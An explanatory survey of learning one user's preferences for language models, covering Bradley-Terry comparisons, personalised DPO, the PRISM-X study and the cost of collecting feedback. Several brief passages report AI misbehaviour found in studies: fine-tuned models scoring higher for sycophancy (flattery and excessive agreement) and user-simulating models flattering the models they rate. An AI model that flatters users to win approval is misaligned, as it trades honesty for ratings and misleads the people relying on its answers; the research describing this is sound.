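# Learning one user's preferences for a language model: the cost of feedback, inconsistent answers and changing preferences

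## How a language model learns one person's preferences

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it first on a very large body of text and then on human judgements about which answers are better. The second stage normally aims for answers that people in general will like. Per-user learning adapts a model's answers to one person, using that person's own feedback. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, described the idea in roughly these terms before the big public chatbots offered it, and gave length, formality and technicality as examples of what a user might want to adjust. They also listed the effort of giving feedback as a risk, describing it as a form of volunteer labour.

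Because of that effort, one person gives few answers. Some of those answers contradict each other, and what the person wants may change. Ordinary training avoids most of these problems by using answers from many people.

### Training on many people's comparisons

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, set out the ordinary procedure in three steps. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers. They then collect comparisons, in each of which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and they train a second model, the reward model, to give the picked answer the higher score. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons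 without a separate reward model.)

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers ask people to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because people find comparing easier and do it more reliably. Feedback can now also come from AI models and automatic checkers, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists alongside annotators and experts.

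Turning picks into scores takes a rule that connects the two, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score *s*, and the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (s_A - s_B)}}$$

The fraction on the right is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The parameter β measures how consistent the person's choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they pick the better answer nearly every time.

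Suppose a user prefers short answers to long ones on work questions, so that a short answer scores 1 for her and a long one scores 0. If β is 1, she picks the short answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If β is 3, she picks it about 95% of the time.

Most reward models leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by deriving Bradley-Terry from a more general model and fixing the scale of the randomness at 1. This does no harm when the scores are used only to rank answers. But we can learn only the product of β and the score gap from comparisons, so a careful person's mild preference looks the same as a careless person's strong one.

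Suppose that 101 people share this user's taste and her 73% consistency, and that their slips are independent. The chance that most of them pick the long answer is below one in 100,000. With only five comparisons, all from her, the chance that most point the wrong way is about 12%. (These figures are illustrative too.) A pooled model, trained on many people's feedback with no adjustment for the individual, automatically gets the protection against inconsistent answers that large numbers provide, but per-user learning loses it.

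Pooling only cancels error where people want the same thing, though, and otherwise it averages their different preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. Pooling gives both styles about the same score, which suits neither user. When the split is uneven, the pooled score favors the larger group's preference. Li and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model, fitted freely to its training data, reproduces the vote shares. If 70% of people always pick the long answer and 30% always pick the short one, the long answer scores about 0.85 points higher, and a language model tuned on that score will write long answers for everybody.

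One difficulty is that the randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula can have different sources. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that the formula can hold even if every annotator answers consistently. In that case, each annotator has a fixed personal bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. With a single user, any randomness comes from inconsistency in her own answers.

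Even when a dataset pools many people's preferences, a small group may supply much of it. Kirk and colleagues pointed to an early OpenAI dataset in which five contractors supplied half of the data, and to one from Anthropic in which about 20 workers supplied 80%.

Li and colleagues tested the 70/30 case with simulated preferences. They took the ten most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit post summaries and relabelled their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Ordinary training produced a model that wrote longer summaries than before. Their personalised version wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. They had predicted this, since the ideal text for someone who always picks the shorter one is empty. The result counts as a success in this test, but no real user would want an empty summary. Comparisons show which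 of two answers a person prefers, and a system can easily take that preference further than the person would want.

### Where the system keeps what it learns

Feedback from a user comes in two kinds. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a comparison, a rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgement the system infers from behaviour: the user rephrases her question, say, or cuts an answer in half before pasting it into an email. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, make a similar division and describe the trade-off. Stated preferences are precise but rare, because people are reluctant to state them, can't put them into words or don't know they have them. Behaviour is plentiful, but it is noisy and often inconsistent. (Their line falls in a slightly different place. They count only outright statements as explicit, so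 a comparison is implicit evidence for them.)

The simplest way to store what the system learns about a user is as text. The system writes notes about her, or looks up relevant parts of her history, and adds them to the prompt with her question. The memory features of commercial chatbots work broadly like this. Notes can draw on any feedback that fits into a sentence. Updating them means editing text, and the change takes effect at the next question. A weakness is that the model may not make good use of what it reads. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a benchmark in which a model must pick the right web function for a particular user. Accuracy rose from 60% with no examples from the user's history to 84% with three, then fell to 80% with ten.

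Other systems store a user's preferences as numbers. Li and colleagues learn a small set of vectors for each user and place them before the prompt, where the language model processes them like extra words. In the simplest version, each user's vectors are the sum of a part shared by all users and a personal offset. Learning them requires comparisons labelled with the user who made them. An adapter holds more information than these vectors. It is a set of extra weights, typically under 1% of the model's size, added to an otherwise frozen model. It can learn from texts the user has written or, in personalised preference fine-tuning, from her comparisons.

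Updating either one normally requires more training, and Du and colleagues warn that training on only a few interactions tends to fit the weights to incidental features. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) carry each user's adapter over from one period to the next and train it only on the new interactions that it doesn't yet predict well. They argue that training on every new interaction would also fit the adapter to the user's passing circumstances.

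Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small scoring model, in effect a reward model for one user, to choose the best of several candidate answers. This usually needs the user's own comparisons, and she has to read two answers to make each one, as *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts scorers by how they use the few comparisons available: some read them as text, some compress them into a vector, and some fine-tune some weights for each user. A new comparison is added to the text, used to update the vector, or used in another round of fine-tuning. The method in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses fine-tuning. It first learns a starting point from many users, so that a handful of examples is enough to adapt the scorer to one user.

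A scorer can't improve on the best candidate it is given, and each extra candidate takes more computing time. It can work without comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a ranker that uses only a profile of the user's content and comes very close to the best comparison-based scorers on one benchmark.

All of these methods have difficulty with the cold start, when a system has little or no feedback from a new user. Du and colleagues note that new or infrequent users often have fewer than ten recorded interactions. Li and colleagues give a new user the generic vectors with no offset, and in their test the result behaved much like the pooled model. If most users prefer long answers, a new user who prefers short ones would therefore get long ones until the system learned that preference.

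### One contradiction, three explanations

Suppose the user compares two answers to a question about a spreadsheet and picks the shorter one. Two weeks later, she compares two answers to a question about a contract and picks the longer one. What should the system conclude about the length she prefers, given that both questions are about work?

The contradiction may be noise, meaning variation in a user's answers that does not reflect a difference in what she wants. She may have been in a hurry, or the two answers may have been about equally good, and she would pick the short one if asked again. Such noise is common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated their comparisons after three days picked the same answer only 68% of the time. With the earlier illustrative scores, noise alone makes two of her choices disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27), so the contradiction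 by itself is very weak evidence of anything.

The apparent change may be context dependence, where she wants different things in different situations but her preferences stay the same over time. Perhaps she has always wanted detail on contracts, where a missed clause is expensive. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests how models handle this with 1,227 pairs of cases that keep the preference and the request the same and change only the circumstances. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market, first with plenty of credit and then with just enough for the self-serve urn. Two people who checked 200 pairs agreed 99% of the time on when the preference applied. Eight recent models, writing their own replies, handled both situations correctly in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. One mistaken reply told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another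 shop later.

Or it may be preference drift, a lasting change in what she wants. For example, she may have moved to a new team and now need the reasoning along with the result. *HorizonBench* (2026) draws on psychological research according to which people form their preferences partly in the situation, and change them with experience, roles and life events. This makes drift hard to distinguish from context dependence in practice, because a new job is also a new situation, though a lasting one.

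The system should ignore noise, attach a condition to the preference if the context explains the choice, and replace the preference if she has changed. People seem to want a system to make roughly these distinctions. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, collected about 1,500 judgements of replies in conversations where a preference was settled, in doubt or revised. When the preference was settled, 90% favoured the reply that acted on it. When it was in doubt, only 8.5% did, and most of the others split almost evenly among replies that asked for more information, checked whether the preference still held, or hedged. After a revision, 6% still favoured acting on the old preference.

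Repetition helps to tell noise from drift. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test built from real user histories, treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated patterns as a possible shift. Another calculation with made-up numbers gives a rough idea of how much repetition this takes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user's taste has reversed since her last answer, and that a reversal would make her favour long answers as strongly as she used to favour short ones. If she picks a long answer, the chance of a reversal rises to 23%. A second long pick in a row raises it to 45%, and a third to 69%. But if all three picks were about contracts, context dependence explains them just as well, and more contract questions won't distinguish between the two explanations. The system would have to see what she now picks on a spreadsheet question.

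### Why the difficulties compound

Each difficulty would be manageable if the user answered hundreds of comparisons a month, but she answers fewer. Du and colleagues describe how the problems make each other worse: sparse observations make drift hard to estimate, while drift and context both reduce how much of the history is relevant to any given question.

*WASP* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly old evidence loses value. The experiment gave a model one chunk of a user's history and tested how well it predicted that user's held-out responses. The most recent chunk helped most on both datasets. On Amazon23, the oldest chunk improved predictions only a bit over a third as much as the newest did. On AbsGen, the oldest chunk made predictions slightly worse than having no history at all. Some of this surely reflects people moving on to new topics rather than changing what they want, but a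 system that relies on the old chunk predicts less well either way.

Suppose the user who likes short answers makes 21 comparisons in a year, still with 73% consistency, and a simple majority count is used to infer her preference. If all 21 comparisons concern one steady preference, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. If only nine concern work questions, the risk of error for those questions is about 7%. If she changed teams in the autumn and only three of the nine came afterwards, the risk from counting just those three is 18%. Including the six older answers lowers the risk only if her taste stayed the same after the move, and three noisy answers are weak evidence of whether it did.

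## Deciding whether individual feedback is worth collecting

Learning from one user's feedback is worth the trouble only if it gives her better answers than a good model trained on many people's pooled feedback would. The comparison should be with a pooled model rather than an ordinary one because training on anybody's feedback may improve the answers, and other people's feedback takes no effort from her.

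*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured that extra gain with real users and found that it was small for most people. This result is the best available starting point for deciding whether to collect individual feedback.

### Four models, judged blind

The experiment builds on PRISM, a 2023 dataset for which 1,500 people rated answers from language models. Each participant started a conversation with their own prompt and rated up to four answers, each from a different model, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they had rated highest, rating two new answers at every turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person.

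Almost two years later, 530 of these people, born in 52 countries, came back for a session that took 52 minutes on average. They compared four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and no training beyond Meta's own.
- The pooled model was the same model after further training on the PRISM feedback, with no record of who had given it.
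- The personalised model learned from the same feedback, but with a set of vectors for each user.
- The prompted model had no further training and read a text about the user before it answered. For some participants the text gave only demographic facts, and for others it added their stated preferences and a summary of their past choices. About half of the participants got a larger, 70-billion-parameter version.

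Each participant went through four rounds: one on any topic, one on her values, one on something controversial and one on her emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 data had not included. In each round she wrote a prompt, saw the four models' answers side by side under neutral labels and picked her favourite. She then talked to each model for at least two minutes, ranked all four, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and stated the most she would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

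### How the personalised model learns

The training method is P-DPO, a personalised form of direct preference optimisation that Li and colleagues developed. Direct preference optimisation reads a score off the language model itself. For user *u*, the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$s_u(y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, u)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training generates the answer when the user's vectors are placed before the prompt, and π₀ is the probability that the original model generates it. An answer scores above zero if training has made it more likely. The constant λ controls how much the model can differ from the original.

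The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the gap between two scores into a probability, as before. Suppose, for illustration, that her vectors double the probability of a short answer and halve that of a long one. With λ at 0.5, the value in PRISM-X, the model predicts that she picks the short answer two times in three. If she picks it more often than that, training pushes the probabilities further apart.

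P-DPO uses every comparison twice. If the user picked answer A over answer B, training minimises

$$-\alpha \log \sigma\big(s_u(A) - s_u(B)\big) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(s_0(A) - s_0(B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and *s*₀ is the score with a generic set of vectors in place of hers. The first term teaches the model about this user, and the second teaches it what users like in general. Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two equal weight. The pooled model came from the same training without any user vectors.

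Forty-six ratings per person are too few to learn a full set of vectors for each user from scratch. Kirk and colleagues therefore had the model learn ten shared sets and represent each user as a weighted mix of them. Only the ten weights are specific to the user, so each person's ratings also help train the vectors of people with similar tastes. But a user whose taste isn't close to any mix of the ten will get a poor fit, and may be the user with the most to gain from personalization.

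### A small gain over the pooled model

| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating, compared with generic | The same, with length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 |

Random picking would have made each model the favourite 25% of the time. The personalised model did best, but the pooled model had most of the same advantage. Pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the 5.78-point improvement in ratings, and individual feedback added the other 1.46 points.

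That remainder is small and uncertain. The reported standard error implies a range of about 0.1 to 2.8 points. The same person's ratings varied by about 22 points between conversations, even after allowing for the model and the topic, so the typical gain is about a fifteenth of that variation. When people ranked the models after talking to them, they put the personalised one above the pooled one 51% of the time. They also said they would pay about 10 cents a week more for it, though nobody actually paid.

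Each person gave about 46 ratings, so the 1.46-point gain comes to roughly 0.03 points per rating. This average is crude, since the first few ratings may account for most of the gain, and the same ratings also helped to train the pooled model. It also ignores that a user gives a rating once and can benefit from it in every later conversation. The ratings might therefore be worth giving for someone who uses the model all day, but probably not for someone who opens it twice a month.

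But an average can hide large differences between people. The average gain in ratings would still be 1.46 points if one user in ten gained 14.6 and everyone else gained nothing. In the rankings, if one user in ten preferred the personalised model 70% of the time and the rest were evenly split, it would win 52% of the time overall, which is within the margin of error. In both hypothetical cases, giving feedback would be well worth it for that one user in ten.

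### What limits the finding

An 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. A stronger model might learn more from the same ratings, or its answers might already be so good that there is less to improve. Kirk and colleagues warn in particular against drawing strong conclusions from the prompted model's poor results, because they didn't optimise its prompts and expect prompting to work better on the strongest models.

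The feedback was also old. Most participants said their written preferences from 2023 still held, but they had rated answers from 21 models of that year. Newer models may no longer have some of the faults they were reacting to.

A more serious limit for many practical uses is that both the conversations and the answers were short. The instructions called for about 50 words, both in 2023 and in the follow-up. The user who wants short answers to work questions would have had little chance to show this preference in her ratings or benefit from it later, because every model already gave short answers. The experiment provides very little evidence about format, depth or length on longer tasks, where one might expect individual differences to matter most.

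The pooled model was also a strong baseline. It was trained on data from a very varied group that included the participants, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a prompt can reveal something about its writer. If participants came back and asked about the same topics in the same way, the pooled model may have adapted to them a little, even without data identifying them.

Participants also favoured longer answers, with each extra 100 characters multiplying the odds that they picked an answer by 1.57. Even under the 50-word instruction, the first answers from the two fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. When Kirk and colleagues held length constant, the personalised model kept an advantage over the generic one in first choices, rankings and ratings.

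They take this as a sign that individual training does more than lengthen answers. The comparison with the pooled model is more mixed. With length held constant, the gap between the two shrinks from 1.46 points to 0.72 in the ratings and disappears in the rankings. It remains in the first choices, where the personalised model's odds of being chosen are 1.14 times those of the generic model, and the pooled model's are only 1.02 times. The first choice is the better test because people may talk longer with a model they already like, which would make length partly a result of the preference. The individual effect is probably real but small.

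Satisfying a real preference may not be good for the user. Kirk and colleagues had another model grade the conversations for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two fine-tuned models scored half a point higher than the other two. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even when comparing conversations of equal length. Some of the measured gain may therefore be worth less than it looks, though pooled training has the same problem.

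### Stronger models with access to personal memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used much stronger models, but gave them information about the user rather than her feedback on earlier answers. Eighty-seven people built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and added events from the past month. For each of a person's recent questions, the researchers retrieved nine relevant memories and had one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) write two answers, one with the memories and one without. The person then said which answer she would rather receive.

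With an ordinary instruction to use the memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about equal. The difference could easily be chance. The researchers also tried a conservative instruction, to use memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, and an aggressive one, to bring in personal context whenever possible.

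| Which answer people preferred | Conservative instruction | Ordinary instruction | Aggressive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with memories | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| The one without | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

So the more the models personalised their answers, the less people liked them. For each person, the researchers chose the 15 questions on which the memories changed the answer most, so these figures don't describe everyday use, where the answers with and without memories would often be nearly the same. They do show that when personal information changes an answer a lot, people are about as likely to dislike the change as to like it.

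The model also made a large difference. Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred the answer with memories when GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) or Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) wrote it, but they preferred the answer without memories when Gemini 3.1 Pro did (59.5% to 30.7%). One feature that counted against an answer was assuming more about the user than her question had established. For someone who likes short answers at work, this could mean a reply that opens by mentioning her job when she only wanted a spreadsheet formula. Collecting more feedback about her tastes won't necessarily fix this, because a system can have accurate information about a user and still use it badly.

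### When the gain is large

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated when learning individual preferences is worthwhile. They compared eight methods on three datasets. The first contains six simulated users with deliberately opposed preferences for expertise, level of detail and style. The second contains eight users, each simulated by a different reward model. The third contains five real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

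Where users strongly disagreed, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods did about equally well, including the one with no personalisation. Li and colleagues' personalised reward model, which shares information across users, was the most accurate method on every dataset. It beat a separate model for each user by up to 6%.

Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by the room for personalisation, which is the gap between how well a pooled model already predicts each user's choices and how consistent those choices are. Individual learning can improve predictions by at most this gap, because no model can reliably predict choices that the user wouldn't repeat.

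A simple case shows how the limits work. Suppose users differ only in whether they want long or short answers, and a share *m* of them is in the minority. Let *f* be the flip rate, the probability that a recorded choice is the opposite of the user's underlying preference. A pooled model that always predicts the majority's choice is right with probability 1 − *f* for majority users and *f* for minority users. A perfect individual model is right with probability 1 − *f* for everyone. The average gain is therefore

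$$m(1 - 2f)$$

If 30% of users prefer short answers and the flip rate is 27%, as in the earlier example, the gain is 0.3 × 0.46, or about 14 percentage points. With perfectly consistent users it would be 30 points, and with a flip rate of 40% only 6. All of the gain goes to the minority. At a flip rate of 27%, a user who prefers short answers gains 46 points and a user who prefers long ones gains nothing. (These figures are illustrative.)

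The same reasoning may explain why individual models had so little room to improve on the Reddit data. Each of the five annotators agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of the comparisons. Dong and colleagues think that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%. If so, even the best individual model could beat the majority vote by only about 3 to 9 percentage points. Their simulated users, by contrast, never contradict themselves, so the large gains on those two datasets are close to a best case.

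The average is also misleading for people with unusual tastes. One of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured that user's preferences, but the pooled model did not, and the personalised reward model captured them only partly, despite having the best average. Li and colleagues prove that the larger the majority, the further the pooled estimate is from what the minority wants. So as a minority shrinks, the average gain from individual learning can fall while each person in the minority has more reason to want it.

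Training a model on one user's preferences can also damage its other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on single users' preferences. On the two simulated datasets, it became better at predicting the user's choices, but its safety and reasoning scores dropped by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalisation tax. On the Reddit data, neither its accuracy at predicting choices nor its safety and reasoning scores changed much. These results are for reward models, and a chatbot whose developer also trains it for safety might lose less. Still, anyone deciding whether to collect individual feedback should test for such losses as well as for user satisfaction.

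### The case for learning from individuals

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training aims at an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the 40% get a model that suits them poorly. The problem grows with the number of things people disagree about, since the same person can be in the minority on formality, on detail and on style. Suppose there were three such questions, each with an independent 60/40 split. Only 22% of users would then be in the majority on all three (0.6³), and the rest would have something to gain. (The three-question case is illustrative.)

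One argument against collecting individual feedback is that pooled models already satisfy most people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen a personalized model, and that some people may be badly served even when average satisfaction is high. PRISM-X tested the first reply by showing participants a personalized model side by side with the pooled one. On average they liked the personalized model only slightly more, by 1.46 points. That average doesn't rule out Gârbacea's second reply, because a small group could still have much more to gain.

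Another objection is that people's preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea replies that some are more stable than others. A liking for plain language or technical depth may last for years, while the wish for a quick answer may depend on a deadline. On this view, a system should model the two kinds separately instead of giving up on both. This is reasonable, but it makes the task harder, because the system must also infer from the same few user responses whether a preference is lasting or temporary.

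On cost, Gârbacea points to methods that need only a few examples per user, and to software that runs thousands of adapters on a single graphics processor. These address the developer's costs better than the user's time. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on a benchmark called LaMP, but Li and colleagues note that LaMP relies on text that users have written or items they have selected, so it doesn't apply directly to learning from comparisons. A model can match a user's writing style without giving her answers she prefers.

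The paper's strongest claim is that personalisation helps people in the minority without making anything worse for the majority. The losses that Dong and colleagues measured count against this. As a remedy, Gârbacea proposes letting a system adapt only style, tone, length, format and level of expertise to each user, while keeping factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone.

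This rule is a sensible aim for a developer, but following it doesn't guarantee a good result. The six simulated users with opposed tastes differed only in matters such as style and expertise, which Gârbacea considers clearly suitable for personalisation, but training on their choices still lowered the safety and reasoning scores. A developer would have to check that training on harmless preferences hasn't made the model worse in other ways.

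### Why the test needs real people

PRISM-X took each of its 530 participants most of an hour. Many researchers have a language model play the users instead, which is much cheaper. Kirk and colleagues checked how well this works by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave the model the participant's demographic details, description of their values and written preferences for AI behaviour.

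In the first version, GPT-4o read the four conversations that the real person had held and ranked the models for her. In the second, it held its own conversations before ranking them. Across the whole group, the estimated strengths of the four models correlated with those from real people at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. However, the first version put the pooled model slightly ahead of the personalised one, and the decision to collect individual feedback depends on how those two compare.

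The simulated users were poor at predicting an individual's favourite model. They picked it 40.1% of the time when they read that person's conversations and 32.3% of the time when they held their own, compared with 25% for random guessing. Real people were inconsistent too, but their ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The researchers estimated that the personalised model had a 31% chance of being ranked first in any given round, so naming it every time would have worked about as well as the simulated users who held their own conversations.

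This explains how a simulation can be right about a group and wrong about its members. The group result requires only that the favourites occur in the right proportions, but a test of per-user learning depends on who holds which. If our user likes short answers and her colleague likes long ones, and the simulation swaps their preferences, the averages come out right but both people get the wrong model.

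The simulated users' rankings also depended on position. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. It also flattered the models far more than real people did, and it chose standard policy debates over the topics people raised. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that better ways of simulating users exist. Those methods would need the same check against individuals before anyone relied on them.

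Automatic judges are biased towards personalised answers, which matters even more for this decision. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the answer with memories in 45% of the comparisons where they had a strong preference. A language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model that could see the memories chose it 81% of the time. A developer who relied on either would conclude that personalisation was a clear success, when users leaned slightly against it.

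A developer can measure the average gain by showing real users personalised and pooled answers of similar length without saying which is which. A single user can't do much with that average. If she preferred the personalised answer 51% of the time, she would need roughly 9,600 blind comparisons, which give a margin of error of one percentage point, to distinguish her preference from chance. If she preferred it 70% of the time, about 24 comparisons would be enough, with a margin of 20 points. She can therefore find out with fairly few comparisons whether she is one of the people who gain a lot.

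## Counting what each answer costs

A user may need only about 24 blind comparisons to find out whether personalisation helps her a lot, but a system needs more answers from her to learn what she likes. Someone has to pay for those answers or wait until she gives them for free. Each comparison also shows her a second response that may be worse than the first, takes some of her attention and uses computing time. Money, delay, response quality, attention and computing have different units, so it makes sense to work out each one separately before combining them.

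### The price of a paid judgement

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £10.40 per participant. The 530 participants made 67,821 judgements, so each judgement cost about 8 pence. This figure understates the cost of feedback, because many of the judgements were quick ratings of the same conversation on several scales. A whole conversation, with all its judgements, cost about 65 pence.

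*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid people $14 an hour for a task of about half an hour, or $7 each. That is 47 cents per comparison if divided among 15 pairs of answers. But 151 of the 972 judgements were discarded because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other problems. The remaining 821 came from 87 people, about nine each, so a usable comparison cost at least 74 cents. Some of the half hour went on building a memory profile, so further comparisons from the same people would be cheaper.

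Careful judgements of longer answers cost more. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) paid 180 people £3.20 each, including a small bonus, to judge three answers of about 200 words on everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. That is £1.07 per answer, which also covered filling in questionnaires and writing down any changes they wanted.

Suppose a comparison costs 50 cents and a company wants ten from each of a million users. It would pay $5 million, or $20 million a year if it repeated the exercise every three months because preferences change. At the same price, 100,000 comparisons for a pooled model would cost $50,000, and the company wouldn't need to buy more each time it gained a user. Per-user learning can use some information from similar people, but it still needs answers from each user.

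### Waiting for free ratings

Companies can avoid this expense by relying on ratings that users volunteer, but few users volunteer any. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant for Google's programmers, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every reply. Over nine weeks, a sample of 372 users sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies.

That is 0.54 ratings per user. At this rate, the average user would take 167 weeks, or a little over three years, to give ten ratings. By then the company would probably have replaced the model she rated at the start, and her preferences might have changed too.

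Most users would take even longer. The 200 ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the 372 people gave no ratings in nine weeks. The researchers had also left out anyone with ten requests or fewer, roughly the less active half of all users.

Other products have similarly low rates. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, about one in every 600 sessions, although these users had opted into a programme for sharing their logs. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, counted how often people put a heart on a reply. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives figures for Asta, an assistant that writes research reports. Implicit feedback was much more common in the three products for which there are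 figures:

| Product | Explicit feedback | Implicit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Google's programming assistant | Thumbs on 0.6% of turns | Positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns |
| Chinese assistant in *UXBench* | 0.16 dislikes per 100 sessions | 26 repeated and 12 rephrased questions per 100 sessions |
| Meta AI | Hearts on about 0.1% of replies | No figure |
| Asta | Thumbs on under 2% of reports | Link clicks on at least 15% of reports from one of its tools |

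Implicit feedback saves waiting, but it is harder to interpret. A user may repeat a question because the reply was wrong, not because of its length. Negative signals are also more common than positive ones. In Google's data, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. If our user gets the short answer she wanted and closes the window, the system has little to learn from.

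People seldom rate answers. Hong and colleagues point out that a rating does almost nothing to help the user finish her task. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people who use the thumbs buttons in Anthropic's Claude are a self-selected group, and that they may mostly rate replies they found notably helpful or notably bad. Such selective rating is a problem even for a system that learns from one user at a time, because someone who rates only very bad answers gives little evidence about whether she prefers a good short answer to a good long one.

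A company can also ask users directly which of two answers they prefer, as Google occasionally does in AI Studio. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat application that does this periodically and lets users skip the comparison before they see either answer. Asking produces comparisons much sooner than waiting for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but it interrupts people and makes some of the answers worse.

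### A worse answer with every comparison

Regret is the total value lost by showing answers worse than the best one available for that user. If *v\** is the value to her of the best available answer and *vᵢ* is the value of each answer she sees, then

$$R = \sum_i (v^* - v_i)$$

Suppose that on work questions a short answer is worth 0.9 to our user and a long one 0.7. (All the values in this part are illustrative.) Showing her only the short answer causes no regret. A comparison also shows her the long one, which adds 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 of regret. This happens even if the system knows her taste perfectly, because it would learn nothing from showing her the same short answer twice. The total regret therefore grows with every comparison, reaching 2.0 after ten and 20 after a hundred. A thumbs rating doesn't add this regret, since the system can show its best answer alone.

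This count assumes every answer on the screen matters. If just the answer she picks matters, she loses 0.2 only when she picks the wrong one. With her flip rate of 27%, that averages 0.054 per comparison, plus the time she spends reading the second answer. The first count seems fairer when she has to read both answers in full before she can carry on.

A company deciding whether to ask should compare this regret with what she would lose if it didn't ask. Let *q* be the probability that the system's best guess about her taste is right. Showing only the answer it guesses she prefers loses her 0.2 × (1 − *q*) on average, while a comparison always loses her 0.2, so asking adds 0.2*q*. If 70% of people like long answers, the system will guess that a new user does too, and asking her adds 0.14. Once it is 95% sure of her taste, asking adds 0.19. As the system becomes more certain, each comparison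 adds more regret and provides less information, which is a good reason to stop asking at some point.

A comparison adds no regret for a user who likes short answers but is still getting long ones, since she would have seen the long answer anyway. It adds the full 0.2 only for users whose default answer was already right.

Comparing two answers whose values differ by 0.02 would add a tenth as much regret. But the user's choice between them would be close to random, so a system that tried to keep regret low by comparing only such answers would need many more comparisons to learn anything.

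### Attention and patience

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) measured the burden of comparisons on ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of an assistive robot and chose how it should behave. The full procedure needed 153 comparisons. The participants completed about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed, or one every 44 seconds, and suffered severe fatigue. A questionnaire about the same preferences took them just over four minutes. Most chatbot users would find answering physically easier, so they may not suffer the same fatigue, but the study shows that comparisons can be a slow way to learn something a person could simply state.

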